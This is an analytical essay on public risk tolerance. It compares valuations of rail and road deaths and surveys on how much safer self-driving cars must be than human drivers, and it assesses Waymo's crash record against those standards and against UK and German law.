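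Respondents who preferred one programme then said how many deaths the other would have to prevent to be equally good. Someone who thought preventing 50 road deaths was as good as preventing 25 Underground deaths valued preventing an Underground death twice as highly as preventing a road death. The average of these ratios was 1.51, which seemed to support a premium of about 50%.

The researchers later decided that averaging the ratios was a mistake. Suppose one person values preventing an Underground death at twice a road death and another values it at half. The average ratio of Underground to road is 1.25, but the average ratio of road to Underground is also 1.25. Their revised method gives each person's preferred programme a score of 1 and the other programme a fraction, and compares the average scores, which are equal in this example. This change reduced the Underground ratio from 1.51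 to 1.16.

In *Public perceptions of risk and preference-based values of safety* (2002), Sue Chilton and colleagues used similar questions to compare deaths on main-line railways and on the roads. In late 1998 they questioned 130 people from four areas of England and Wales, in groups of four or five. Participants valued preventing a rail death 0.83 times as much as preventing a road death. Only 20% considered the possibility of large accidents a valid reason to put rail safety first.

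The Ladbroke Grove crash then gave the team an unplanned chance to test whether a disaster would change people's minds. In early 2000 they questioned another 150 people in the London commuter area, making sure at least 40% were regular rail users. The ratio rose to 1.003, and to 1.157 among people who travelled at least 1,000 miles a year by train. The share who wanted to put rail first because of large accidents rose only to 23%. Since the second group came from a different area and included more rail users, the crash may not have caused even this small change.

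People did dread rail accidents more than road accidents, but this made little difference to what they would pay. Jones-Lee and Spackman suggest that the low chance of dying on a train offsets the dread. This is plausible, but it makes the results harder to interpret. The two programmes prevented the same number of deaths, so the lower starting risk on the railways shouldn't have mattered to someone who cared only about that number. Some participants may have chosen the roads because they saw a bigger problem there.

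The samples were small and no real money changed hands, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. But all of them are far smaller than the gap in actual spending. Even the discarded estimate of 1.51 would justify paying only about £1.2 million to prevent a rail death in 1994, while ATP would have cost about £14 million per death prevented. When people compare rail and road deaths directly, they may want to pay slightly more to prevent the rail death, but not ten times more. By July 2002 HSE had stopped encouraging the use of a higher figure for rail, and in 2003 the railway industry adopted the road value for all its accidents.

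Many people also overestimate how dangerous trains are. Wolff cites a survey in which about 1,000 people guessed how many passengers died in British railway accidents each year. Excluding extreme answers, the average guess was 99, when the true figure was about six. People who believe this could reasonably ask for expensive safety systems. The mistake is less likely to affect their answers when a question states how many deaths each programme would prevent.

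### Blame as an explanation for the gap

Wolff's explanation is that people care about what causes a death as well as how likely it is. He compares two train derailments that are equally likely and kill the same number of people. One happens because the railway company has neglected the track, the other because a car bursts a tyre, skids through a fence and ends up in front of the train. People will blame the railway for the first accident and may even sympathise with it over the second. Standard risk analysis treats the two accidents as identical because it is based only on the harm and its probability.

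Blame may help explain why safety standards differ between rail and road. A train collision is almost always the railway's fault, and the passengers are blameless. A road death is usually the fault of one of the drivers, who may also be the victim, and seldom of an organisation that could have prevented it. Once a device such as automatic train protection (ATP) exists, whoever declines to buy it knowingly accepts deaths it would have prevented. Evans describes how this leads railway managers and ministers to the principle that all preventable accidents should be prevented, regardless of cost.

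Wolff cites shame and reputation as well as blame. A railway company can't transfer its safety budget to a dangerous road junction or a hospital, but it can make sure that the next disaster doesn't happen on its own tracks. An airline can't risk looking less safe than its competitors, even when all of them are very safe. Citizens may also feel ashamed to live in a rich country where only a driver's reaction to a light and a bell prevents a collision. There is some evidence that blame influences the railway industry itself. *The role of blame in the risk management of everything*, which draws on interviews and focus groups with about 580 people, found that blame was central to how British railway organisations react to and manage risk.

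Wolff thinks this weakens what he calls the irrationality argument, that spending more to save a life on the railways than on the roads must be irrational because the same money could save more lives on the roads. The argument succeeds only if saving lives is the sole purpose of safety policy. A society might also want to reduce fear, or to make a special effort to prevent deaths that are someone's fault. Societies already spend more on catching murderers and preventing terrorism than the number of lives saved would seem to justify.

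One difficulty is that the public's own valuations provide little support for an explanation based on blaming the railway. A 2006 study described by Jones-Lee and Spackman compared the value people place on preventing different kinds of rail death, using face-to-face interviews with 1,033 people and an internet survey of 1,957. The values below are relative to preventing the death of one responsible adult passenger in a train accident.

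| Death prevented | Relative value |
|---|---|
| Passenger in a large collision caused by signal failure | 1.18 |
| Responsible passenger who trips and falls from a platform | 0.86 |
| Child trespasser taking a short cut | 0.70 |
| Adult trespasser taking a short cut | 0.41 |
| Drunk passenger who falls from a platform | 0.33 |

People gave much less weight to victims they could blame. But they valued preventing a death in a collision that was clearly the railway's fault only about 1.4 times as highly as preventing the death of a careful passenger who tripped, and the size of the collision may explain part of that difference. Wolff could reply that blame develops after an accident, when there are victims and someone to hold responsible, and that a calm choice between programmes doesn't measure it. The small change after Ladbroke Grove is evidence against that reply, though those participants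 were comparing rail with road, not judging who was at fault.

Train deaths also aren't the only travel deaths for which someone is to blame. When Wolff was writing, roughly 3,500 people died on British roads each year. About 1,500 of them were outside cars, and drunk or reckless drivers killed some of these. If deaths caused by wrongdoing deserve priority, these victims have as good a claim as train passengers. The railways get more attention partly because one crash produces a single defendant and a public inquiry, which reflects how people assign blame more than how much wrongdoing there is.

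An organisation's wish to avoid blame may not serve the public. It may make sense for a railway company to spend £10 million to avoid responsibility for one death, but taxpayers may be paying, and the same money could prevent several deaths elsewhere. Wolff describes what influences people's attitudes and takes no view on whether policy should follow them. He doubts that better information would do much to calm public fear, and suggests that an almost useless safety device could be the cheapest way to reduce it. This depends on the device reassuring people, and he offers no evidence that train protection does.

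Caution on the railways can also push people towards driving, which is more dangerous. After a broken rail derailed a train at Hatfield in 2000 and killed four people, the industry imposed speed restrictions across the network while it checked the track. The disruption led passengers to drive instead, and Wolff cites an estimate, whose origin he could not trace, of up to five extra road deaths in the first month. The effect is probably much smaller when safety spending only raises fares. Evans and a colleague modelled a system like ATP paid for through higher fares, and found that some passengers would switch to driving but total deaths would hardly change.

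## How much safer people say self-driving cars must be

Rail and road deaths differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which difference people care about. Self-driving cars allow a cleaner comparison, because the journey, the road and the possible crash stay the same and only the driver changes. The passenger also gains time to read or sleep. If the risk people accept depended only on benefits, they should accept slightly more from a self-driving car than from a human driver.

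Almost every survey finds that people want self-driving cars to be safer than human drivers, but how much safer depends heavily on the question. Answers from China and South Korea imply that self-driving traffic should be four to five times as safe as human driving. In the United States, only 11% of respondents said they would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver.

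### The four-to-five-times result

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, developed the method with 499 people in China. Liu, Wang and Vincent (2020), in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, repeated it with 549 people in South Korea. Interviewers approached people in places such as parks, bus stations and shopping malls, and randomly gave each person a questionnaire about either human-driven or self-driving traffic. Everyone first read statistics on road deaths and injuries. The self-driving group also read a description of the cars and was asked to imagine a future in which self-driving cars provided all daily transport.

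Respondents then rated eight yearly death rates, from 1 in 1,000 people to 1 in 10 million. For each rate they chose "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept", and the researchers counted the last two answers as acceptance. The researchers worked out how many times safer respondents thought a self-driving car should be by comparing the two groups, rather than asking directly.

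In both groups, the share of people accepting a risk rose steadily as the risk fell, and a logarithmic curve fitted the answers closely. For deaths, the Korean curves are:

Human driving: share accepting = −0.121 × ln(risk) − 0.891

Self-driving: share accepting = −0.096 × ln(risk) − 0.752

Here "risk" is one person's yearly chance of dying and "ln" is the natural logarithm. Each tenfold cut in the risk of human driving adds about 28 percentage points to the share of people who accept it. Setting the share to 0.5 and solving for the risk gives the level that half of people accept, which is 10 in a million for human driving and 2.2 in a million for self-driving. Self-driving traffic would therefore have to be about 4.6 times as safe as human driving for as many people to accept it.

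| Share accepting the risk | Human driving, Korea (yearly deaths per million people) | Self-driving, Korea (yearly deaths per million people) | Ratio, Korea | Ratio, China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 53 | 18 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 10 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| 70% | 2.0 | 0.28 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| 80% | 0.86 | 0.098 | 8.7 | 6.4 |

A regulator who wants half the public to accept self-driving cars would therefore need them to be four to five times as safe. For 80% to accept them in Korea, they would need to be almost nine times as safe. The average ratio was lower for less serious harm, at 3.5 in both countries for property damage and, for injuries, 4.0 in Korea and 2.4 in China.

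The ratio of 4.6 makes the two groups look further apart than their answers were. At a risk of 1 in 100,000, the curves show 50% acceptance for human driving and about 35% for self-driving. This 15-point gap produces such a large ratio because acceptance changes slowly with risk. If acceptance of self-driving had been five points higher, the ratio would have been below 3.

People find very small probabilities hard to grasp, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who barely distinguishes 1 in 100,000 from 1 in a million will give similar answers to both, which flattens the curve. On a flatter curve, the same dislike of self-driving cars produces a larger ratio. Some of the four-to-five-times figure may therefore come from difficulty with small probabilities rather than a demand for safety.

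The samples are another weakness. About four in five of the Chinese respondents were under 40, and none of the Chinese or Korean respondents could have had much experience with self-driving cars. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable, but it doesn't make either representative of the population. The finding that people want self-driving cars to be safer looks solid, since it appeared in both countries and at all three levels of harm, but how many times safer is much less certain.

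### Less risk than people already run

Most respondents also rejected the current risk of ordinary driving. The death rate on Korean roads was 8.5 per 100,000 people a year, about eight times the rate that half the respondents would accept from human drivers. By the fitted curve, only about a quarter of respondents would call the actual rate acceptable. In China the actual rate was 18.8 per 100,000, about 90 times the rate that half would accept, and only about one in seven would call it acceptable. Respondents had just read the road statistics, so they can't all have been unaware of the danger.

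The Korean result is close to what Fischhoff's team found in 1978, when Americans wanted motor vehicles to be several times safer. Liu and colleagues explain it much as HSE would, by saying that people tolerate more risk than they find acceptable so that they can use cars. Half of respondents would accept a self-driving risk of 2.2 in a million in Korea and 0.5 in a million in China, which are on either side of HSE's "broadly acceptable" line of 1 in a million. Respondents may have been describing a risk they could forget about rather than the most they would tolerate.

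The absolute figures can't serve as limits, because a government that applied them evenly would have to ban human driving first. The ratio between the figures for self-driving and human driving is more useful, because whatever led people to understate the risk they would accept probably affected both groups.

Liu and colleagues nevertheless use both kinds of figure to propose three bands, modelled on the tolerability of risk framework. Self-driving cars no safer than human drivers would be unacceptable, cars four to five times as safe would be tolerable, and cars dozens to hundreds of times safer than current traffic would be broadly acceptable. The figure of hundreds comes from China, where the real death rate is 376 times what half of respondents would accept from self-driving cars. But the real rate is also 90 times what respondents would accept from human drivers, so only the remaining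 factor of about four is due to automation.

They don't want regulators to adopt the scheme directly, partly because RAND's modelling suggests that waiting for much safer cars would lead to many avoidable deaths. Engineers have used the numbers anyway. *Derivation of harmonised high-level safety requirements for self-driving cars using railway experience* cites the four-to-five-times result as a measure of what society will accept.

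### Trust, fear and the decision to ride

Liu and colleagues ran three more studies of imagined taxi rides to find out why people accept less risk from self-driving cars. They told 292 Chinese students that either a taxi driver or a self-driving car had "the average safety performance of all human drivers". The students rated their fear, dread, trust and acceptance of the trip's risk from 1 to 10. Those who imagined the self-driving car scored 6.3 for fear and dread combined, against 4.0 for those who imagined the human driver. They also trusted the car less (5.4 against 6.4) and found its risk less acceptable (4.7 against 5.4).

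Either fear or distrust could have caused the lower acceptance. The researchers used mediation analysis to estimate how much each contributed. The self-driving car lowered trust by 1.00 point, and each point of trust was associated with 0.47 points of risk acceptance, so the analysis attributed about 0.47 points of the 0.73-point gap to lower trust. Fear and dread had no clear effect on acceptance once the analysis accounted for trust.

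A study of 273 Korean students gave the same result and also measured willingness to ride. Fear and dread accounted for roughly 1.2 points of the gap of about 1.5 points in willingness to ride, and trust for 0.4 (the estimates add up to slightly more than the gap). Dread seems to influence people's willingness to get into the car far more than their judgment of what risk is acceptable.

The researchers then told another 120 Koreans that the self-driving taxi was five times as safe as the average driver and compared their answers with those about the human driver.

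| Average rating in Korea, 1 to 10 | Human driver | Self-driving taxi, equally safe | Self-driving taxi, five times as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear and dread | 3.5 | 6.4 | 5.4 |
| Trust | 6.2 | 5.1 | 6.0 |
| Acceptance of the risk | 4.6 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Willingness to ride | 6.1 | 4.6 | 5.6 |

People accepted the risk of a self-driving taxi five times as safe as a human driver almost exactly as much as they accepted the human driver's. Liu and colleagues treat this as confirmation of their original figure, but the evidence is weaker than that because they tested only one multiple, and a car two or three times as safe might have done as well. They also reused the human-driver answers from the earlier study instead of assigning people at random. The more useful finding may be that people still feared the taxi much more than the human driver, even though trust had nearly recovered. A safety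 record may be enough to persuade people that such taxis belong on the road, but a company that wants passengers also has to deal with their fear.

The trust result is hard to interpret because trust may partly mean belief in the stated safety figure. The students read that the car was as safe as the average driver, but they had no way to check. They had spent years around human drivers and probably none around self-driving cars. A student who doubted the figure would give a low trust score and want a margin for error, much as the nuclear and aviation rules add protection against mistakes in the risk estimate. Wanting that margin would be sensible when evidence is limited, and the margin ought to shrink as the cars build up a safety record. If students still distrusted the cars after a long and well-documented record, their distrust would need another explanation.

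Trust also appears to matter in more recent American data. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, sorted 5,255 adults into four groups by their views on the risks and benefits of AI. The groups more worried about AI also saw local driving hazards as more serious. But whether a group thought AI would drive better or worse than people depended on its trust in AI, not simply on its level of worry.

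Trust in self-driving cars can also depend on who programs them and on passengers' experiences with human drivers. In *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi (2026)*, one user objected that the programmers who build robotaxis "may not even hold a driver's license". Others felt safer without a human driver because they had ridden with drivers who sped and rushed through yellow lights. One woman recalled late-night arguments with taxi drivers that had intimidated her, a danger that crash statistics leave out.

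### Safer than which driver?

Regulators and companies often promise a car that is "safer than a human driver". Nees (2019), in *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?*, points out that this must mean safer than the average driver, because the comparison uses statistics for the whole population. Most of the American drivers he surveyed thought they drove more safely than average. Most also wanted a self-driving car to be safer than they thought they were before they would feel reasonably safe riding in one, buy one, or allow such cars on public roads.

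Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, measured this better-than-average effect and its relation to the safety people demand. They ran three studies with a total of 4,566 Americans, and registered their hypotheses and analysis plans before collecting data. The first study drew 1,745 usable responses from a nationally representative panel. They defined a car as 10% safer than the average driver if it avoided 10% of the accidents average drivers have. On that scale, Liu's figure of four to five times as safe equals 75% to 80% safer.

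Respondents used a slider from 0 to 100% to set the minimum safety level at which they would ride in a ride-hailing company's self-driving car. Only 11% chose 10% or less. They used a similar slider to estimate what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and the median answer was 66%. The more safely people thought they drove, the safer they wanted the car to be. Whether respondents rated themselves safer than a given level predicted their willingness to ride at that level better than age or sex did.

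Most drivers can be safer than average, so the 66% figure doesn't by itself prove that most people are deluded. Suppose that 10 of every 100 drivers are reckless and each crash once a year, while the other 90 each crash once in ten years. Together they have 19 crashes a year, or 0.19 per driver. The careful drivers crash about half as often as that, so nine in ten drivers are safer than average. If everyone drove like them, there would be 47% fewer crashes. They would be right to refuse a self-driving car that only matched the average, because it would nearly double their risk.

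The slider also gave people no way to say that they were worse than average, and Shariff and colleagues suspect that many misread it as a ranking. They therefore asked another national sample of 896 people what percentage of American drivers they were safer than, and the median answer was 76%. The median driver is safer than only half of drivers, so this does show overconfidence. Part of the demand for safer cars therefore comes from people overrating their own driving, and part from the sound point that the average includes a minority of dangerous drivers.

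The 11% figure is also a poor forecast of what people will do. In both national samples, even fewer people were willing to ride with a *human* driver who was at most 10% safer than average. Yet Americans ride in taxis and hired cars every day without asking for a safety record, and the typical driver is presumably not much safer than average. Survey respondents can choose a high level of safety without giving anything up, so they have little reason to choose a low one, while real passengers have to weigh safety against the fare, the wait and their other ways of getting there.

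### Correcting overconfidence, and what remained

If overconfidence makes people demand too much safety from self-driving cars, correcting it should reduce how much they demand. Shariff and colleagues tested this with 1,925 online workers in 2018. Half of them read that most people wrongly rate themselves above average, with driving as one of the examples. After reading this, they claimed on average to be safer than 61% of drivers, compared with 73% among people who had read nothing.

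The correction also lowered the standard they set for a human driver, but had no detectable effect on the one for a self-driving car. Overconfident people tend to set stricter standards, but this experiment suggests that overconfidence isn't the main reason people demand so much of self-driving cars. This correlation might partly reflect how people use a slider, since someone who favours high numbers will give a high answer to both questions.

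Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, argues that people's illusion of being above-average drivers slows the adoption of cars that could save lives, because they compare new technology with an idealised version of themselves. The failed attempt to correct this illusion counts against his view, since participants who revised their opinion of their own driving still demanded just as much safety from the car.

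The better-than-average effect does help explain why people prefer less automation for themselves than for others. *Acceptance of Automated Vehicles Is Lower for Self than Others* (Agarwal, De Freitas and colleagues, 2024) reports this preference in a representative sample of 580 Americans and again in a replication with 193. In a further experiment with 803 people, the difference came from participants' high opinion of their own driving, not from a belief that the cars would perform worse for them than for others. Overconfidence can thus make drivers reluctant to let a car drive for them, but something else makes people stricter with machines in general.

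A good driver has a reason not to ride in a car that drives worse than she does, but that doesn't give her a reason to keep it off the road, because she is safer whenever it replaces a more dangerous driver. Yet most of Nees's respondents wanted the car to drive better than they do before it was even allowed on public roads. A regulator who adopted that standard would stop everyone from riding in the car for a reason that applies only to people who drive better than it does.

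### A stricter standard for the machine

Algorithm aversion is the reluctance to use a computer's judgement even when it is at least as good as a person's. Earlier studies had mostly found it in tasks such as predicting students' performance and making medical diagnoses. Shariff and colleagues tested for it in driving by asking some people about a self-driving car and others about a human driver with the same safety record. Among the online workers, those asked about the human driver wanted, on average, one safer than 68% of drivers, while those asked about the self-driving car wanted one safer than 79%. In the first national sample, the difference was clear only at high levels of safety.

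A few people seemed willing to accept more risk from a self-driving car than from a human driver. In the second national sample, 19 respondents would have ridden in a self-driving car that ranked among the very worst drivers in the country, but only one would have ridden with a human that bad. The researchers suspect that these few were enthusiastic about the technology.

These percentages can't be converted into Liu's ratio, since being safer than 79% of drivers is not the same as having 79% fewer crashes, but the two measures agree on the direction. The percentages also show that most of the standard isn't specific to self-driving cars, because people wanted even a human driver to rank well above the median for safety.

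Lack of control is one likely reason people demand more safety from self-driving cars than from human drivers. Reviews of algorithm aversion find that people trust a computer less when they have less control over its decisions, and a passenger in a fully self-driving car has almost none. But a taxi passenger has no more control, so this can't be the only reason. Passengers may feel that they could at least speak to a taxi driver, or that the driver shares their interest in arriving alive.

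Another possible reason is that people feel betrayed when a product meant to protect them causes harm. Shariff and colleagues describe experiments by Koehler and Gershoff (2003) in which people reacted especially badly to such harm. Participants chose a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working over one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm. If failure and harm are equally bad, they accepted almost twice the risk to avoid being hurt by the vaccine. A self-driving car sold as a way to save lives could provoke the same reaction when it kills somebody. Shariff and colleagues therefore advise the industry to emphasize safety less in its promises.

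Whether betrayal aversion is a mistake depends on what people care about. It led anyone who wanted only to stay alive and healthy to choose the wrong vaccine. But some people may think dying from a safety device is worse than dying from bad luck. Death rates don't measure that preference, although acting on it raises a person's risk.

People's aversion to self-driving cars doesn't extend to all automation. Zhang and Steinbach, in *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation*, found that American drivers became more comfortable with fully automated trains and subways between 2019 and 2025, but less comfortable with robotaxis and self-driving private cars. A general dislike of computers would have affected drivers' comfort with the trains too. Trains differ from cars in that they run on their own tracks.

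### Surveys since 2024

The best-known surveys date from before most people could hail a driverless taxi. Newer ones use different questions, so they can't show directly whether the four-to-five-times figure has changed. But they suggest that many people, at least in Britain, would accept a much lower safety requirement.

British law requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as a "careful and competent" human driver. In December 2024 the consultancy DG Cities asked a representative sample of 1,000 people how safe a self-driving car would have to be, compared with such a driver, before they would use it. Suraci reports the results in *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*.

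| Safety compared with a competent and careful driver | Share willing to use the car |
|---|---|
| Slightly less safe | 3.7% |
| As safe | 36.8% |
| Slightly safer | 56.5% |
| Much safer | About 75% |

More than half of the British respondents would use a car that was only slightly safer, compared with 11% in the American survey. The British benchmark is stricter, because a careful and competent driver isn't drunk, tired or looking at a phone. The wording was also easier to understand, since "slightly safer" requires no arithmetic. Attitudes may have softened too, but the difference in wording is large enough to explain the gap without that. About a quarter wouldn't use even a much safer car.

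People were more willing to allow self-driving cars than the older surveys might suggest. In February 2025, DG Cities asked about support for introducing them widely on British roads. According to Electronic Specifier's *Drivers lack proper ADAS understanding with new purchases*, support rose from under half to nearly three-quarters if the cars would cut the number or severity of deaths and serious injuries by 5%. Respondents were told to assume this benefit, but in practice they would have to take it on trust. Only 30% trusted manufacturers to assess the safety of their own cars, and over half wanted an independent regulator or government body to oversee the assessment.

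Respondents in the first British survey also greatly underestimated the danger of human driving. On average, they guessed that 11,402 people were killed or seriously injured on British roads in 2023. The true figure was 29,711, and 92% guessed too low. People who underestimate this danger will see less need to replace human drivers. But the Chinese and Korean respondents had read the road statistics before answering and still held self-driving cars to a higher standard, so better information would probably close only part of the gap.

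Concern about human drivers doesn't reliably increase support for AI driving either. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement*, analysed a national American survey and found that people who saw local driving as more dangerous were slightly more favourable to AI driving, other things being equal. But they were also less enthusiastic about AI in general, which made them less favourable to AI driving, and the two effects almost cancelled out. The survey was taken only once, so it can't show that worry about the roads caused either attitude.

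Other research suggests that people prefer human supervision, which may not protect them. Zhang and Steinbach found that drivers increasingly preferred systems that assist with driving but leave a person to supervise, and saw them as safer. Stewart (2026), in *Acceptance of Self-Driving Vehicles in the United States*, asked people to choose between packages of safety features. Their choices depended most on how often the car would ask the driver to take over and how it would warn of a failure. How the car would keep itself safe after a failure was not a main factor. Yet when Stewart tested how well people supervised an automated system, they noticed only 15% of its errors on average. A limit based on these preferences would still favour human supervision over a car that can fail safely by itself.

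To prepare its safety principles for self-driving cars, the British government commissioned deliberative research, in which participants learn about a subject and discuss the trade-offs before giving a view. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026) says the findings will inform what the department expects of the cars. *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research*, by Csuvar, Houghton and colleagues, recommends further work on how to explain the "careful and competent" standard to the public. Deliberation suits the question better than a slider because it lets people consider the drawbacks of a stricter standard.

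Inexperience remains a problem even in cities where robotaxis operate. MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that only 5% of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents had recently used a driverless ride service, and that most doubted its safety. *Global drivers and barriers to the public acceptance of autonomous vehicles* (2026) examines attitudes in 17 countries toward cars that drive themselves in some conditions but can hand control back to the driver. It warns that acceptance may change substantially once drivers have used such cars on real roads.

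## Robotaxis on public roads: rules, safety record and reaction

By the end of June 2026, cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over that distance in the same cities, which makes them about 5.6 times as safe on injuries. That meets the standard of the Chinese and Korean survey respondents, who wanted self-driving traffic to be four to five times as safe as human driving. But American regulators never set such a standard, and passengers began riding long before anyone could measure whether the cars met it.

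### The crash record

Waymo publishes its crash rates and the data behind them. The figures cover Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, and include every crash, regardless of who caused it.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
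| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The last row represents about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that an earlier peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers, covering 56.7 million miles, found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries. Waymo's advantage has therefore lasted while its mileage grew almost fivefold.

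The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made an independent comparison and found a smaller but still large difference. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 977 incidents that robotaxi companies had reported to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. They removed incidents that happened off public roads, that weren't really crashes, or in which a human was driving the robotaxi. They read the remaining 736 reports and judged that a reasonable person would have told the police about only 22% of the incidents, even with the doubtful cases included.

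Driverless Waymos had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). By this measure, Waymos are about three times as safe as human drivers, which is less than the survey respondents wanted. However, the measure includes many crashes that hurt nobody. For crashes with non-fatal injuries, the reduction was 81%.

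Most of the serious crashes also seem to have been other drivers' fault. *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (Understanding AI, 2026) reviews Waymo's accounts of 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Only one crash involved a moving Waymo that hit somebody and might have been to blame. The car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica after braking from 17 to 6 miles an hour.

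Waymo's other possible mistakes mostly came from stopping in the wrong place or for too long. One car stopped on a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge. An SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Another Waymo ran over the foot of a teenager who had climbed out while the car was moving, and it stayed on his foot for over eight minutes. These accounts come from the company and may favour it. But IIHS also found that Waymos were rear-ended 40% less often than human-driven cars, though with only 13 such crashes, the difference could be chance.

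### Which human drivers to compare

Waymo and IIHS compare the robotaxis with everyone who drives in an area, including drunk, distracted or reckless drivers. This is the right baseline for predicting whether replacing ordinary driving with Waymos would reduce crashes, but it doesn't show that a Waymo drives as well as a careful person. In simulations, Waymo also tests its system against an imaginary driver who is sober and always watching the danger, but nobody knows how many miles real people drive in that state, so there is no crash rate to compare. As a rough guide, if careful drivers had half as many injury crashes as the average, Waymo would still have 64% fewer than careful drivers.

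Waymo puts the injury crash rate for human drivers in San Francisco at 6.71 per million miles, while IIHS puts it at 1.27. Waymo adds an estimate for the 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to police, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. IIHS uses police reports from the whole urban area and a different period. These choices change the human rate fivefold, but Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes in San Francisco by both methods, 90% fewer by Waymo's and 76% fewer by IIHS's.

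Philip Koopman, an engineer, and William Widen, a law professor, had warned about this problem in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024). They point out that differences in roads, weather, vehicles and drivers can change the risk by as much as the four-to-five-fold safety margin people ask for. In Pennsylvania, for example, the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest.

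They also warn that a new car's safety equipment can hide bad driving by its computer. If automatic emergency braking makes a car much safer and its self-driving system makes it slightly more dangerous, the car may still be safer than the average human-driven car, which in their example is 12 years old and has no such brakes. Waymo cites an insurance study of 25 million miles that partly answers this objection. Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, almost the same as the 92% reduction compared with all human-driven cars.

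Another bias is that nearly half of the Waymos in IIHS's 64 crashes had nobody inside, so fewer people could get hurt. That is a real benefit to the public, unless the empty cars add enough traffic to cause more crashes overall.

### Whether the mileage settles the death rate

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so it takes far more driving to measure them. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, researchers at the RAND Corporation, worked out the distance in *Driving to Safety* (2016). If deaths are independent and happen at a constant rate r per mile, the chance of driving m miles without one is:

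chance of no deaths = e^(−r × m)

To show with 95% confidence that its robotaxis are safer than human drivers, a company must drive them without a death for about three times the average distance human drivers cover per death. Over that distance, cars with the human death rate would have about a 5% chance of causing no deaths.

| Human baseline | Miles per death or fatal crash | Death-free miles needed |
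|---|---|---|
| US rate used by Kalra and Paddock | 92 million per death | 275 million |
| US rate used by Koopman and Widen | 74 million per death | 222 million |
| UK rate used by Koopman and Widen | 192 million per death | 575 million |
| Waymo's four cities in the IIHS study, without freeways | 45 million per vehicle in a fatal crash | 136 million |

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million death-free miles, but they include fatal crashes. IIHS found no fatal robotaxi crashes from July 2021 to December 2024. Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 incident tracker* lists a January 2025 crash in San Francisco as the first fatal crash involving an empty self-driving car. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, hit the back of an empty Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian. Less than a second later, another vehicle ran over the rider and drove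 away, according to Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025).

The last row of the table gives the fairest baseline because it counts vehicles involved in fatal crashes, whoever was at fault. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, while Waymo's cars were in at least two. If its cars were no safer than human drivers, the chance of two or fewer would be about 6%, slightly above the usual 5% cut-off for statistical significance. The record therefore suggests a lower death rate but doesn't quite establish one, and Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to report deaths separately.

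A third death came after that mileage was recorded. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a car in Dallas hit a man, who was then thrown against a Waymo in the opposite lane. With three fatal crashes, Waymo would need about 352 million miles to pass the same test. It had driven 220 million miles by March 2026 and was adding about 50 million a quarter, so it could reach that distance around the end of the year. Another fatal crash would raise the required mileage.

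Even enough miles would not rule out a disaster, because the formula treats crashes as independent and a fleet of robotaxis shares the same software. Koopman and Widen worry that a bad update or a large power cut could cause many severe crashes at once. Similarly, in April 2026, robotaxis run by the Chinese service Apollo Go stopped all over Wuhan, some of them on freeways. Understanding AI reports that several crashes seem to have followed. Apollo Go had driven over 118 million driverless miles by February, but the Chinese government publishes no crash data, so outsiders can't add those miles to the safety record.

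### What the law asks for

An ethics commission set up by the German transport ministry concluded in 2017 that governments should license automated cars only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers, a standard it called "a positive balance of risks". Koopman and Widen report that the German car industry has since used this as its main guide to acceptable safety. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is stricter. It requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make self-driving cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make the roads safer overall.

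A car can meet one of these standards and fail the other. In the earlier example of 100 drivers, ten of them reckless, the average was 0.19 crashes a year and the careful drivers' rate was 0.1. A self-driving car that crashes 0.15 times a year would have a positive balance of risks but fail the British test. Britain could keep such a car off the road even if it would save lives.

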